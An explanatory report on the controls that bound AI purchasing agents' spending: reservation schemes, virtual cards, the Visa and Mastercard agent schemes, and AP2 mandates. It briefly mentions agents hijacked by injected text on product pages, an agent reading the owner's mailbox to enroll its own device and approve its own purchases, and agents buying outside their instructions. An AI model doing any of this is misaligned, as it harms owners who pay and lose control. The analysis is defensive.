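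Rented machines need a different kind of reservation, because they keep costing money until they stop. If *b* is the bill so far, *r* the maximum rate of charging, *h* the longest time a shutdown can take and *B* the cap, shutdown has to begin while *b* + *rh* ≤ *B* still holds. With a $500 cap and machines that cost $10 an hour and take up to half an hour to stop, it has to begin before the bill passes $495. This assumes the Airlock can read the current bill at any moment, but cloud billing data arrives late.

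The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent. For a simple budget, though, the agent only has to prove an addition and a comparison, which an ordinary program could perform without any proof. Proofs are more useful for terms that a fixed rule cannot capture. Recording each payment before issuing it and using a provider that enforces its limits together protect the $500. The proof cannot establish that any particular provider enforces its limits.

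### TrustBound

Stopping an agent does not stop the payments it has already requested. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the provider, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Before closing the trip's accounts, the business needs to know which payments have gone through and whether any more could.

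TrustBound is a payment service that records each payment in a journal before authorizing it. To close the accounts, it stops accepting new entries and issuing new authorizations. Nandi and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the journal then contains every payment that has happened or still could. Once each of these has either gone through or permanently lost its authorization, no further payment can happen. If the provider also reports each outcome truthfully, the business knows exactly which payments took place.

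The fence alone is not enough, because a payment authorized earlier can still go through. The journal also doesn't include payments made by another route, such as with a second credential that the service doesn't control, so the owner has to close those routes. The provider has to report truthfully and must never revive a payment after declaring it canceled. Nandi and colleagues tested their software only against a simulated provider, but one test exposed a flaw. A worker looked up a payment that was still unfinished, a second worker recorded its final outcome, and the first then recorded its older reading. The service treated this as a contradiction and could never close the accounts. The researchers fixed this by changing how the service ordered such readings.

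The theorem does not prove that a spending cap holds, because it counts payments rather than dollars and leaves out partial captures, refunds and the use of several providers. The software has a separate rule for money, which keeps a claimed allowance reserved even after the business retires it. Suppose a trip has a budget of $500, and an agent claims a $300 allowance from it before starting work. If the business later retires the allowance, the agent can no longer use it, but it may already have spent the money, or a payment may still be on its way. If the software returned the $300 to the budget, another agent could spend the full $500 while the first agent's $300 went through, for a total of $800. The software does release an allowance that no agent has claimed, because it carries no such risk. The rule is safe but wasteful, because the software has no automatic way to recover the unused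 part of a claimed allowance. If the first agent spent only $120, the other $180 stays reserved.

### How permissions add up in AESP

An owner who writes a separate permission for each purpose has to work out what the permissions allow together. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for cryptocurrency wallets in which an agent can have several policies, and a payment goes ahead if any one of them permits it. Each policy can check the size of the payment, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the method, whether a person has reviewed the first payment, the balance that would remain, and the agent's running totals. If no policy permits the payment, the request goes to the owner. The software checks the totals and reserves the amount in one step, so parallel payments can't use the same remaining allowance. It keeps the reservation after a signed payment leaves the wallet software,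 because the agent could still submit that payment.

Each payment has to satisfy all the conditions of a single policy, so an agent cannot combine the high limit of one policy with the long list of recipients of another. But it can use each policy in turn over a series of payments. For example, if one policy covers the day and another covers the night, the agent can make payments at any hour.

The total an agent can spend depends on whether its policies share a counter. Suppose the laboratory writes three policies, for datasets, machines and software, each with a limit of $500 a day. If each policy had its own counter, the agent could spend $1,500 a day. AESP keeps one total per agent for each asset and compares it with the limit of whichever policy is being checked. Once the agent has spent $500 on datasets, it can't buy machines or software that day either. If the limits differ, the agent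 can spend up to the highest one. Adding an emergency policy with a limit of $2,000 a day would let the agent spend $2,000 in total, but everything above the first $500 would have to meet the emergency policy's conditions.

This protection does not extend across assets, because AESP treats a token on each blockchain as a separate asset and does not convert between them. If the three policies cover the same dollar-pegged token on three different blockchains, each has its own total and the agent can again spend $1,500 a day. In general, the most an agent can spend in a day is the sum of each asset's highest limit. Totals are also separate for each agent the owner sets up, so two agents with $500 each can spend $1,000 together. Sub-agents are an exception, because AESP takes their limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also deducts what they spend from it.

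To keep total spending to $500, the laboratory would need a further dollar cap on all payments, whichever policy permits them. AESP has no such cap. It requires the owner's biometric confirmation to raise a budget, but an agent that could reset the running total could exceed the budget without raising it. Wang therefore requires the totals and reservations to be in storage that the agent cannot write to, and the signing software to be out of its reach. The paper describes a plan to test the protocol on 1,500 simulated requests but gives no results.

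## Virtual cards with limits set by the issuer

The laboratory can also have a card issuer keep the running total. The issuer is the company that provides a payment card and approves or declines each purchase. For agents, issuers mostly offer virtual cards, which are card numbers created by software, each with its own limits. An agent can use one at any online shop that takes ordinary cards, so sellers don't have to adopt anything new.

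### One purchase from checkout to payment

Suppose the laboratory's agent buys a dataset for $280. It types the card number, expiry date and security code into the seller's checkout form. The seller's payment company sends an authorization request to the issuer through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard.

Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes what happens next with cards that Stripe runs for businesses. Stripe checks that the laboratory's balance covers the amount, the card is active and the laboratory's spending controls allow the purchase. It can then send the request to the laboratory's own program, which has two seconds to approve or decline it. If the program doesn't answer in time, Stripe applies a default chosen by the laboratory. If the laboratory has no such program, Stripe approves the purchase unless it has its own reason to decline.

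Once the purchase is approved, Stripe deducts $280 from the laboratory's balance and holds it. The seller normally captures the money within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, neither the spending controls nor the card's status applies at capture, and captures of approved payments always succeed. The issuer can therefore refuse a purchase only at authorization. Freezing the card an hour after the purchase stops the agent's next purchase, but the laboratory still pays for this one.

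### What the issuer can check

According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, an owner can cap the amount per purchase or per period, and can allow or block countries and merchant categories (codes for a seller's line of business). A control that names individual merchants is still in private preview.

These rules are easy to get wrong because a limit on one category of seller doesn't block spending in the others. If the laboratory sets only a limit of $500 a month on software sellers, the agent can still book a $700 hotel. Stripe's default limit of $500 a day on new cards won't prevent this, because it applies only when the owner sets no limit at all. The laboratory also needs a list of allowed categories.

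A limit can apply to a single card or to the cardholder, the person or business to whom Stripe assigns the card. Ten cards with limits of $100 each allow $1,000 in total, but a cardholder's limit covers all of that cardholder's cards. Spending on a replaced card counts toward the new card's limit, so an agent can't reset its total by replacing the card.

Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. Two $300 purchases made a few seconds apart might therefore both get past a $500 limit, which is the race condition that a reservation is supposed to prevent. The account balance may limit spending more reliably, because Stripe deducts each purchase on approval. If the laboratory keeps only $500 in the balance, the second purchase should fail for lack of funds. But the laboratory's other cards draw on the same balance, so this is practical only if the agent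 is the main user of that balance.

### Charges that exceed or escape the limit

Spending controls don't apply at capture, so a card's limit won't stop a seller from capturing more than the authorized amount, and the laboratory still has to allow a margin for this. The margin depends partly on the card network. Checkout.com's seller guide, *Overcapture a payment*, lists a tolerance of up to 15% for most purchases on Visa cards outside the European Economic Area. For Mastercard, it lists only US restaurants, which can capture up to 20% extra on US cards. A dataset seller that uses Checkout.com could therefore charge $575 on a $500 Visa authorization, but no more than $500 on a Mastercard authorization of the same amount.

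The owner can try to recover an overcharge afterward. In an example from Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a seller authorizes $75 but collects $92, and the owner disputes the extra $17. Owners have 110 days to submit a dispute. A hotel that adds room service to a bill may instead request further authorization, which the issuer can decline like any other request.

Subscriptions can outlast the card's expiry date, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards. To stop them, the owner has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder. An agent can also start a subscription without spending anything by signing up for a free trial. The seller may check that the card is valid without charging it, and by default Stripe approves such checks if they pass basic security tests. The first charge comes when the trial ends, perhaps long after the agent has finished its work.

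A single-use card closes after one purchase, which prevents most repeat charges. But a seller can sometimes make a force post, which means capturing a payment without requesting authorization, for example after taking a card while its terminal was offline. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes a single-use card that closes after a $15 purchase and then receives a $5 force post. Network rules require Stripe to process the second charge, so the owner pays both and may have to file a dispute.

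Single-use cards can also block purchases the owner wanted. Many sellers first test a card with a small authorization. Stripe doesn't count a test of $1 or less as the card's one payment unless the seller captures it. Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards*, however, warns that a Fluz card may lock after a verification. The expense-card company Spendesk tells customers that a card loaded with the exact price may fail because the test and the purchase together exceed the balance, and suggests a slightly higher budget. PEX's *Single use vendor cards are automatic* recommends a small buffer if the final amount can vary. These buffers let the agent spend a little more on each card.

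If a second charge would be a real loss, Fluz advises owners to set a spending limit and a lock date as well as the single-use lock. The limit should cover the card's whole lifetime, because a monthly limit refreshes and the card could be charged again if somebody unlocked it later. For the cards described in Airwallex's *Authorization controls*, the owner chooses single or multiple use when creating the card, and nobody can change the choice afterward.

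### Cards made for agents

Mercury launched its Agent Cards in August 2026. Its chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers were already giving ordinary virtual cards to agents by hand (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, 2026). According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, only a person can create an agent card, change its daily, weekly or monthly limit, or unfreeze it, and only in Mercury's web or mobile app. The agent connects through a programming interface or a command line, where it can retrieve the card's number, expiry date and security code. It can also create ordinary virtual cards there, but it can't use them at a checkout because Mercury never releases their numbers to it.

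A limit set by the issuer is a good way to keep the agent from changing how much it can spend, provided the agent can't log in to the app. But the card number becomes harder to protect once the agent has it, because it is then present wherever the agent runs, including the AI provider's systems. PYMNTS reported that companies also control which merchants and categories an agent card can pay, but Mercury's guide describes only limits on the amount, and Mercury promises more detailed controls later.

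Stripe sells two kinds of card for agents. One is a one-time card that consumers can get through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent files a spend request with the amount, the seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters. The customer has 30 minutes to approve it, and Link then gives the agent a card number for that purchase. The agent never sees the customer's real card number. If shipping or tax raises the price, the agent has to ask for approval again. Stripe advises developers to have the one-time number written to a file so that it doesn't remain in the model's transcripts.

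The customer's approval is a reliable check only if the information on the screen is accurate. For a one-time card, the agent supplies the seller's name, web address and the explanation, so an agent that has followed an injected instruction could make the wrong purchase look legitimate. When the seller accepts one of Stripe's payment tokens instead of a card number, Link, not the agent, identifies the seller. At launch, every request needed a person's approval, but Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe planned to let customers set spending limits and choose when agents could buy without asking.

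Stripe's other product, Issuing for agents, lets a business create and manage cards with its own software. Requests to create a card or change its limit include the account's secret key, so anyone who has the key can raise the limit. Stripe's guide suggests that agents track spending and freeze cards, and a business can permit an agent to create cards. If a business gives all these jobs to the purchasing agent, it no longer separates using the money from setting the limit. It would be better to run the monitoring program on a different machine from the agent and keep the key there.

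Privacy, another company that issues virtual cards, markets them for use with agents. Its *AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared* describes cards that work at one merchant, in one category or for one transaction. The user sets the limit beforehand and can pause or close a card from the website or mobile app.

| Card | Who creates it | Who can raise its limit | Whether the agent sees the number |
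|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Agent Card | A person, in Mercury's app | A person, in the app | Yes |
| Stripe one-time card through Link | Link, after the customer approves a request | The customer, by approving a higher amount | Yes, but not the number of the customer's real card |
| Stripe Issuing for agents | The business, or an agent it has permitted | Anyone with the account's secret key | Yes, at an ordinary checkout page |
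| Privacy card | The user | The user, who sets the limit beforehand | Yes, if it fills in the checkout form itself |

None of these limits covers a payment from another card or account.

### Within the limit but outside the authority

The main criticism of card limits is that an agent can obey all of them and still buy something nobody authorized. In the earlier example, an agent had approval to renew a contract with one supplier but bought from a cheaper one. The issuer can't detect the mistake because it doesn't receive the terms of the approval and usually doesn't learn what the agent bought.

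Stripe's guide includes a sample authorization request for $99 at a business called Acme Supplies in San Francisco, with a category code that covers computers and software. The request would look the same whether the agent bought the keyboard it was told to buy or a $99 game. If the shop also sold gift cards, the agent could buy one and spend it somewhere the virtual card's rules didn't apply. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference that discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

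The owner often bears the loss. Mercury holds a company responsible for its agent's purchases, as it would for an employee's, although the company keeps its normal right to dispute a charge. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). American Express, by contrast, has pledged to pay if agents go wrong, Kubinec reports in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (2026).

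Owners can narrow the gap with cards that work at only one merchant. Such a card would have stopped the switch to a cheaper supplier. But somebody has to choose the supplier and create the card before the agent starts, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent shop around. The card also doesn't restrict what the agent buys from that supplier. Stripe's customers can build a similar check by attaching the permitted merchant's name to the card and comparing it with the name in each authorization request. In Stripe's sample, the name attached to the card is "supplier_acme" and the name in the request is "Acme Supplies", so a check for an exact match would decline a legitimate purchase.

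Another remedy is to require a person's approval for purchases above a certain amount. The approval has to come before checkout, because two seconds is too short for anyone to read a request and decide. The agent has to wait, and with Link it has to start again if nobody answers within 30 minutes. A high threshold leaves small unauthorized purchases unchecked and lets the agent avoid review by splitting a large one, but a low threshold produces so many requests that people may start approving them without reading. A more recent approach is to use signed records of what the user authorized, which are meant to give the other parties to a payment the information that a card limit lacks.

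Owners can also match each charge to an order and a receipt after the purchase. Of the three remedies, only this one can catch a wrong item after an honest approval, because the receipt lists what the seller supplied. Stripe suggests attaching an order number to the card so that software can do the matching. But a charge usually takes a day or two to settle, and the agent may have used what it bought by then. Getting the money back may also be difficult. In Stripe's example, the $17 overcharge can be disputed because nobody authorized it, but the issuer did authorize the $99 for the game.

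### Banks that block agents and merchants that pay more

In November 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with credit card numbers that its customers had given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's summary, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

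A bank login is much more powerful than a virtual card, since it may give an agent access to the whole balance and the account's settings. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the largest US banks were turning away agents that tried to log in with a customer's password. Outside agents could see accounts at big banks but couldn't move money on their own. This restriction helps keep control of the money separate from the agent, even if it inconveniences customers.

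JPMorgan does not seem to object to agents in general. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) cites a December 7 report by The Information that the bank was in talks with leading technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards. Card networks have begun to issue substitute card numbers for agents, which also means customers do not have to hand over their real ones.

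Agents can make purchases with Stripe's one-time cards, but PYMNTS reports that merchants object to them because they count as commercial cards, which cost more to accept than consumer cards. The one-time number protects the customer, but the merchant pays the higher fee even though the purchase may be an ordinary household one. Merchants could respond by raising prices or by refusing the cards, which would leave agents with fewer places to use them.

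## Agent payment schemes of the card networks

Visa and Mastercard are building systems in which an agent pays with a card its owner already has. Visa also collects the owner's instruction before the purchase and compares the charge with it. A virtual card can hide the owner's real card number from the agent, but its issuer usually doesn't learn what the owner authorized.

### Tokenization

Tokenization replaces a card number with a token, a substitute that works only under conditions set by the card network. A merchant submits the token like any other card number, the network looks up the real card in its own records, and the issuing bank approves or declines the purchase.

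Visa describes tokens that work only when a particular agent is buying something for its user. A card network can also restrict a token to one merchant, amount or period. Basis Theory connects developers to the card networks, and its guide *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* describes credentials that expire after one use.

These conditions determine what a thief gains by copying a token. With an ordinary card number, he can shop almost anywhere until someone cancels the card. With a single-use token for a $280 dataset, he can spend at most $280 with the same seller, and only if the agent hasn't paid yet. Unused tokens should therefore expire quickly, but in Basis Theory's example the credential lasts as long as the user's permission to buy, about five weeks. A thief who takes over the agent doesn't need to steal a token, because he can make the agent request new ones, up to whatever the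 user has approved.

### A purchase through Visa Intelligent Commerce

Visa Intelligent Commerce is a group of services that let agents pay with their users' Visa cards. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), written for businesses that put agents on their own websites, gives the example of a shopper who wants size 10.5 black running shoes for no more than $150.

The shopper first enrolls her card. The agent's software sends the card details to Visa, which creates a token but doesn't activate it until she proves her identity. Her bank may, for example, text or email her a one-time code or ask her to confirm in its app. She also creates a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on her phone or computer and that she typically unlocks with her fingerprint or face.

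Next, the agent's software turns her request into a purchase instruction. The instruction must include a description, an expiry time and a "decline threshold", which is $150 here. It can also specify a preferred merchant and a quantity. She approves the instruction with her passkey, and Visa returns an identifier for it.

After she chooses a pair of shoes, the agent asks Visa for payment credentials. Its request includes the instruction's identifier, the merchant's name and web address, and the exact total. Visa checks the agent's digital signature and compares the request with the instruction. If the agent asks for $170, Visa should refuse. Otherwise the agent receives the credentials and can enter them in the merchant's checkout form.

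The merchant then requests payment, and Visa compares the charge with the agent's earlier request. If the agent asked to pay one shop $140, a charge of $160 or from another shop shouldn't match. If everything matches, Visa sends the transaction to the bank for approval, according to a Visa executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

Visa can make this comparison only if it knows that the shop in the agent's request is the one submitting the charge. The agent gives the shop's name and web address, but the charge arrives with an identifier from the merchant's bank. Visa acknowledges that the system needs a way to link the two. The comparison takes place at authorization, so, as with virtual cards, it might not stop a merchant from capturing a larger amount later.

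The comparison is weaker still for the goods themselves. The agent can list the products when it requests credentials, but Visa's guide makes this optional, and the information comes from the agent. In Basis Theory's sample requests, a user approves up to $500 to "plan and book a trip to Europe", and the agent then obtains credentials to buy two widgets from Amazon at $99.99 each. The guide describes an instruction's spending rules as a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry date, and the purchase breaks none of them.

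An approval is more useful if the user knows what she is approving. In Visa's guide, the shopper approves the instruction before the agent shows her any shoes. In another example on Visa's developer site, a cardholder named Julie chooses her shoes before she approves the purchase. Julie has better information, but her agent can't buy the shoes while she is away.

### Whether the agent can change its Visa limit

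The agent's software can ask Visa to update an instruction, including its spending limit. Visa's guide requires the software to report how and when the user proved her identity and the result, but lists the passkey data as optional. If Visa accepted the software's report of an approval without verifying it, anyone who controlled the software could raise the limit. An owner should therefore check that Visa requires a new passkey approval for every increase.

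Basis Theory separates these powers more clearly. The key on the developer's server can create and update instructions and retrieve credentials, but a new instruction stays pending until the user approves it with her passkey. The approval screen shows either a merchant's name or a description that the developer supplies, so she may approve a "trip to Europe" without seeing who will receive the money.

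The passkey doesn't protect the limit if the agent can create one too. By default, Basis Theory's software lets a user on a new device prove her identity again and create another passkey. If her bank offers to email the code and the agent can read her mailbox, the agent might be able to enroll its own device and approve its own purchases. The developer can set the software to reject unfamiliar devices, and the user can keep the bank's messages out of any mailbox the agent can read.

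The guides also don't make clear whether several purchases under one instruction share its limit. If each purchase gets the full limit, an agent with a $500 instruction for a trip could buy a $400 flight and then a $400 hotel room. The owner can stop further purchases by removing the card from the developer's application, which makes the card's active instructions unusable. But Basis Theory offers no way to look up what an agent has spent, so the owner has to check the card statement.

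### Mastercard Agent Pay

In 2025, Mastercard introduced its Agent Pay program, which also uses consumers' existing cards. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenized versions of the cards their users have chosen, so that users keep their rewards and payment preferences.

A purchase begins in a conversation, where the agent recommends products and Mastercard adds a way to pay for them. At the merchant's website, the agent identifies itself and then fills in the usual checkout form. It enters what Mastercard calls a Dynamic Token Verification Code, a token formatted to fit standard card fields, so the merchant doesn't have to build a new checkout page.

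Mastercard has also developed a record called Verifiable Intent, which shows who authorized the agent and what they authorized it to buy. According to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer*, Mastercard published the specification for anyone to use and promised tools for combining it with Agent Pay.

In September 2026, Mastercard rolled out a virtual card that lets an agent buy things online without checking in before each purchase (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). The cardholder can limit the amount, restrict the retailers or require approval before checkout. If the cardholder chooses only the first two, those limits have to work without anyone supervising the agent.

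### Agent Pay for Machines

Some purchases are too small for anyone to approve one at a time. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. On June 10, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines for such payments, some worth only fractions of a cent.

In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop asks an agent to build its website. The agent finds suppliers of images, a domain name and hosting, and proposes a plan with a budget. The owner approves the plan and sets a spending limit. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) records the limit. The agent then pays with vouchers, which are signed credentials that suppliers can check without using the blockchain each time. The suppliers add up their vouchers and submit them for payment in ordinary currency or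 stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency).

The vouchers make small payments fast, but they bring back the problem of parallel payments. If the coffee shop's limit is $500, the agent could give three suppliers vouchers for $200 each and exceed the limit by $100, unless the system reserves money for each voucher. Mastercard guarantees payment to suppliers and promises that software will enforce the limit, but it doesn't explain in its example how the system counts outstanding vouchers. If the system counted them only at settlement, the suppliers would still be paid, and either Mastercard or the coffee shop would have to cover the extra $100.

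The table shows who holds each limit in the two networks' schemes.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and expiry of a Visa instruction | Visa, when the agent requests credentials | The user, if Visa insists on her passkey |
| Merchant and total for one Visa purchase | Visa, when the merchant requests payment | The agent, by making a new request under the same instruction |
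| Amount and retailers on Mastercard's virtual card | Presumably the card's issuer, when it authorizes the purchase | The cardholder |
| Budget in Agent Pay for Machines | Mastercard's system | The business that approved the plan |
| Credit limit on the underlying card | The bank | The bank |

Like the limits on virtual cards, these don't cover the agent's other cards and accounts.

### How a merchant recognizes an agent

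Merchants often block automated visitors, so they need a way to let shopping agents in. Because any program can claim to be a well-known agent, the card networks rely on digital signatures. The agent's operator keeps a private key and registers the matching public key. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website with the private key, and the merchant checks the signature with the public key.

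Companies must join Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and register through the Visa Agent Registry Service before their agents can make live purchases with Intelligent Commerce. Visa checks an agent's signature again when the agent requests payment credentials, so an unregistered agent can't get credentials this way, even if the merchant is willing to sell to it.

Mastercard's framework uses Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for signing web requests. Merchants can check the signatures at their content delivery network, the servers that pass traffic between a website and its visitors. Mastercard says this lets merchants admit the agents it has approved and block untrusted traffic without deploying new code.

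A valid signature doesn't show that the agent is doing what its owner wants. If text on a product page hijacks the laboratory's agent, the agent will still sign its requests correctly. Torre, speaking for Visa in PYMNTS's *Visa Says AI Can Shop*, presented the protocol as addressing both an agent's legitimacy and whether it acted appropriately. The signature can help show that the agent is legitimate, but judging its conduct requires a record of what the user asked for.

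A merchant also depends on how carefully the network checked the agents it registered. Visa lets an intermediary, called an Agent Enabler, connect agents from many companies and manage their onboarding and certification. A careless intermediary could let an unreliable agent in through an approved connection.

On June 10, 2026, Visa (2026) announced an Agentic Registry and a feature called Agent Scoring. A score could help merchants tell which registered agents behave well. But if merchants or banks began to refuse agents with low scores, an owner who had broken no rule could lose the ability to buy, and would need a way to challenge the score.

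### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

Stripe also has its own token for agents, the Shared Payment Token, which lets one seller charge a buyer's saved payment method up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The agent passes the token to the seller, who makes the charge through Stripe. The agent never needs the card number, and a thief can't use the token with another seller.

Stripe enforces these limits itself. If the saved payment method is a card, the charge still goes through the card network to the bank, which can decline it. In practice, Shared Payment Tokens differ from the networks' tokens mainly because the seller has to support them, whereas an agent can type a network token into an ordinary checkout form. Stripe also works with the networks, and Mastercard lists it among the first supporters of Agent Pay for Machines.

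### What worked by autumn 2026

Reports disagreed about whether Visa payments in ChatGPT were ready. On June 10, *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported that Visa had embedded its network in the chatbot, which could now buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. A day later, *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you* (Hale, 2026) described the payments as still to come. Visa (2026) wrote in its own announcement that it "will provide" its network and security infrastructure, which supports Hale's account. The feature was therefore announced on June 10 but may not have been working yet.

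Visa promised spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants for purchases in ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier shopping feature in ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, was prone to errors, according to Ortutay and Sweet. OpenAI charged merchants 4% of each sale. Few merchants adopted the feature, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026. Visa and OpenAI haven't disclosed what merchants or customers will pay under the new arrangement.

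Visa Intelligent Commerce was partly in use by mid-2026, when Basis Theory told developers that it was live in the United States for consumer cards from most banks. It didn't support JPMorgan Chase cards or commercial cards, so the laboratory couldn't have enrolled a company card. Foreign cards might enroll but then fail at purchase. Visa's developer guide still labeled the passkey service a pilot, and The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* reported that a related product that also handles other networks' cards was being piloted with selected partners. In September, according to Sataua, Visa still described Intelligent Commerce as being deployed.

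Mastercard's plans were also more ambitious than what developers could use. In September 2025, Mastercard planned to enable all US cardholders for Agent Pay by the holidays. In mid-2026, Basis Theory described Mastercard as live in the United States but still offered developers access to Agent Pay only through a limited waitlist. Agent Pay for Machines is at an earlier stage. Mastercard announced it with more than 30 partners, who were to help test its main uses and agree on common rules.

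By late October, PYMNTS was reporting that merchants and payment processors were preparing for tokenized purchases by agents. This doesn't show that many people make such purchases, and consumers seem reluctant. In a survey of US and British fashion shoppers cited by Sataua, only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under preset conditions, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them at all. They were more interested in price alerts and comparisons between shops, and 35% chose each as a valued feature.

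ACI Worldwide, a payments company with an interest in the market, commissioned the survey, which covered only fashion shoppers. People might trust an agent more with printer paper than with a coat. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) that consumers will gain confidence through use. He may be right, but then early mistakes, and who pays for them, matter more.

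### Protection for buyers and control over agents

The card networks' best argument is that banks already check card purchases for fraud and cardholders can already dispute charges. Mastercard told *Fortune*, where Sataua's article appeared, that buyers would have the same protections when an agent pays. For an agent's owner, this is an advantage over a payment method that offers no way to get money back.

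Existing dispute rules don't settle what happens when an agent makes an authorized payment for the wrong thing. Torre gives the example of sneakers that arrive in the wrong size and colors. The buyer has an ordinary complaint against the shop if it sent the wrong pair, but if the agent ordered the wrong pair, the shop did nothing wrong and someone else has to bear the cost. When *Fortune* asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorized purchase, Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone. A Verifiable Intent record might show that the agent exceeded its instructions, but it doesn't determine whether the owner, the agent's developer or the bank should pay.

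The main objection to the schemes is that they give the networks power over which agents can trade. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide called the competition a "land grab for infrastructure standards" that could keep commerce in the networks' environments for decades. ACI may have commercial reasons to object, but Visa's requirements offer some support for the concern. A developer needs Visa's approval to move from testing to certification, and again to move to live purchases. According to Basis Theory, Visa's lawyers also require videos of how users enroll a card and approve a payment. These checks may keep out careless developers, but they also favor companies that can spare the time, and they let a network block an agent even if the agent's owner is satisfied with it.

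Some of the networks' choices limit this power. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent openly. A merchant that uses an open standard such as Web Bot Auth can in principle accept agents that no card network has approved. Mastercard (2026) also presents its Agent Connect product, announced in September, as a way for merchants to stay in control when they sell through agents. Open standards help less with payment, because a merchant can admit an unregistered agent to its website but can't issue it a Visa token.

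If an agent is refused a token, its owner can still give it an ordinary virtual card. This works only while banks and merchants accept such purchases. JPMorgan, for example, has decided to block agents from using its customers' card numbers.

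## Signed payment mandates

Visa keeps a user's instruction in its own records, so companies outside its system can't check a purchase against that instruction. A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The agent carries it from one company to the next, and each can check it. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for such mandates in September 2025.

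A program signs a mandate with a private key, as it does an agent's requests to merchants, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the record has changed. A signed record can also contain a digest (a short code computed from another record), which ties the two records together. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key on exactly this record, but not that the key's owner read it or agreed with it.

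### Open and closed mandates

The current version of AP2, 0.2, dates from April 2026. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a shopping standard that builds on AP2, still referred to version 0.2 in its release of August 25, 2026.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and authorizes what the agent buys. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money and authorizes payment for that purchase. Both contain the digest of the merchant's signed offer, so a thief can't attach the payment mandate to a different purchase. Using separate mandates also protects the user's privacy, because the payment companies don't need to see which items the agent buys.

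A mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate authorizes one finalized purchase at an exact price. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent hasn't found yet. The agent later signs a closed mandate that must meet those conditions.

Many descriptions of AP2 still use the names from the first version, which had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) calls the content of the intent mandate a free-form goal, such as buying a certain running shoe in size 10. Software can't reliably test a purchase against a sentence like that. The open mandates in version 0.2 contain separate conditions that an ordinary program can check, such as a maximum amount or a list of merchants.

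Google announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing the alliance's specifications for purchases by agents, so the card networks also help to lead work on the open alternative to their own schemes.

### Two tickets with the user present

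Suppose a user asks an agent for two concert tickets and stays to approve the purchase. The agent finds a pair for $180. Under AP2, the user approves the mandates on a screen called the "trusted surface". A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. AP2 also gives a role to the merchant's payment processor. It treats every agent as a potential attacker and forbids using a language model to run the trusted surface.

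| Step | Who signs, and with which key | What the signature fixes | Who checks, and what happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merchant prepares the checkout | The merchant, with its own key | The tickets and the price | Under UCP, the company running the agent checks the signature before showing the checkout to the user, and treats an invalid one as an error |
| The user approves both mandates | The trusted surface, with the user's key or the agent provider's key | The checkout's digest, the payee, the amount and the payment method | The user reads the details and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. If she declines, the agent gets no mandates |
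| The agent asks for the means of payment | Nobody signs a new mandate | Nothing new | The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, or returns a signed error |
| The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant | Nobody signs a new mandate | Nothing new | The merchant compares the mandate with its current checkout, and returns a signed error if they differ |
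| The payment goes through | The processor and the merchant each sign a receipt | The outcome | The processor first checks that the token is for this checkout, and should reject the payment if it isn't |

If the merchant raises the price to $195 after the user has approved $180, the mandate no longer matches the checkout. A dishonest merchant could skip its own check, but the payment mandate also fixes the amount, and the credential provider and processor check it separately. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles. If the merchant is also the processor, only the credential provider's check is independent.

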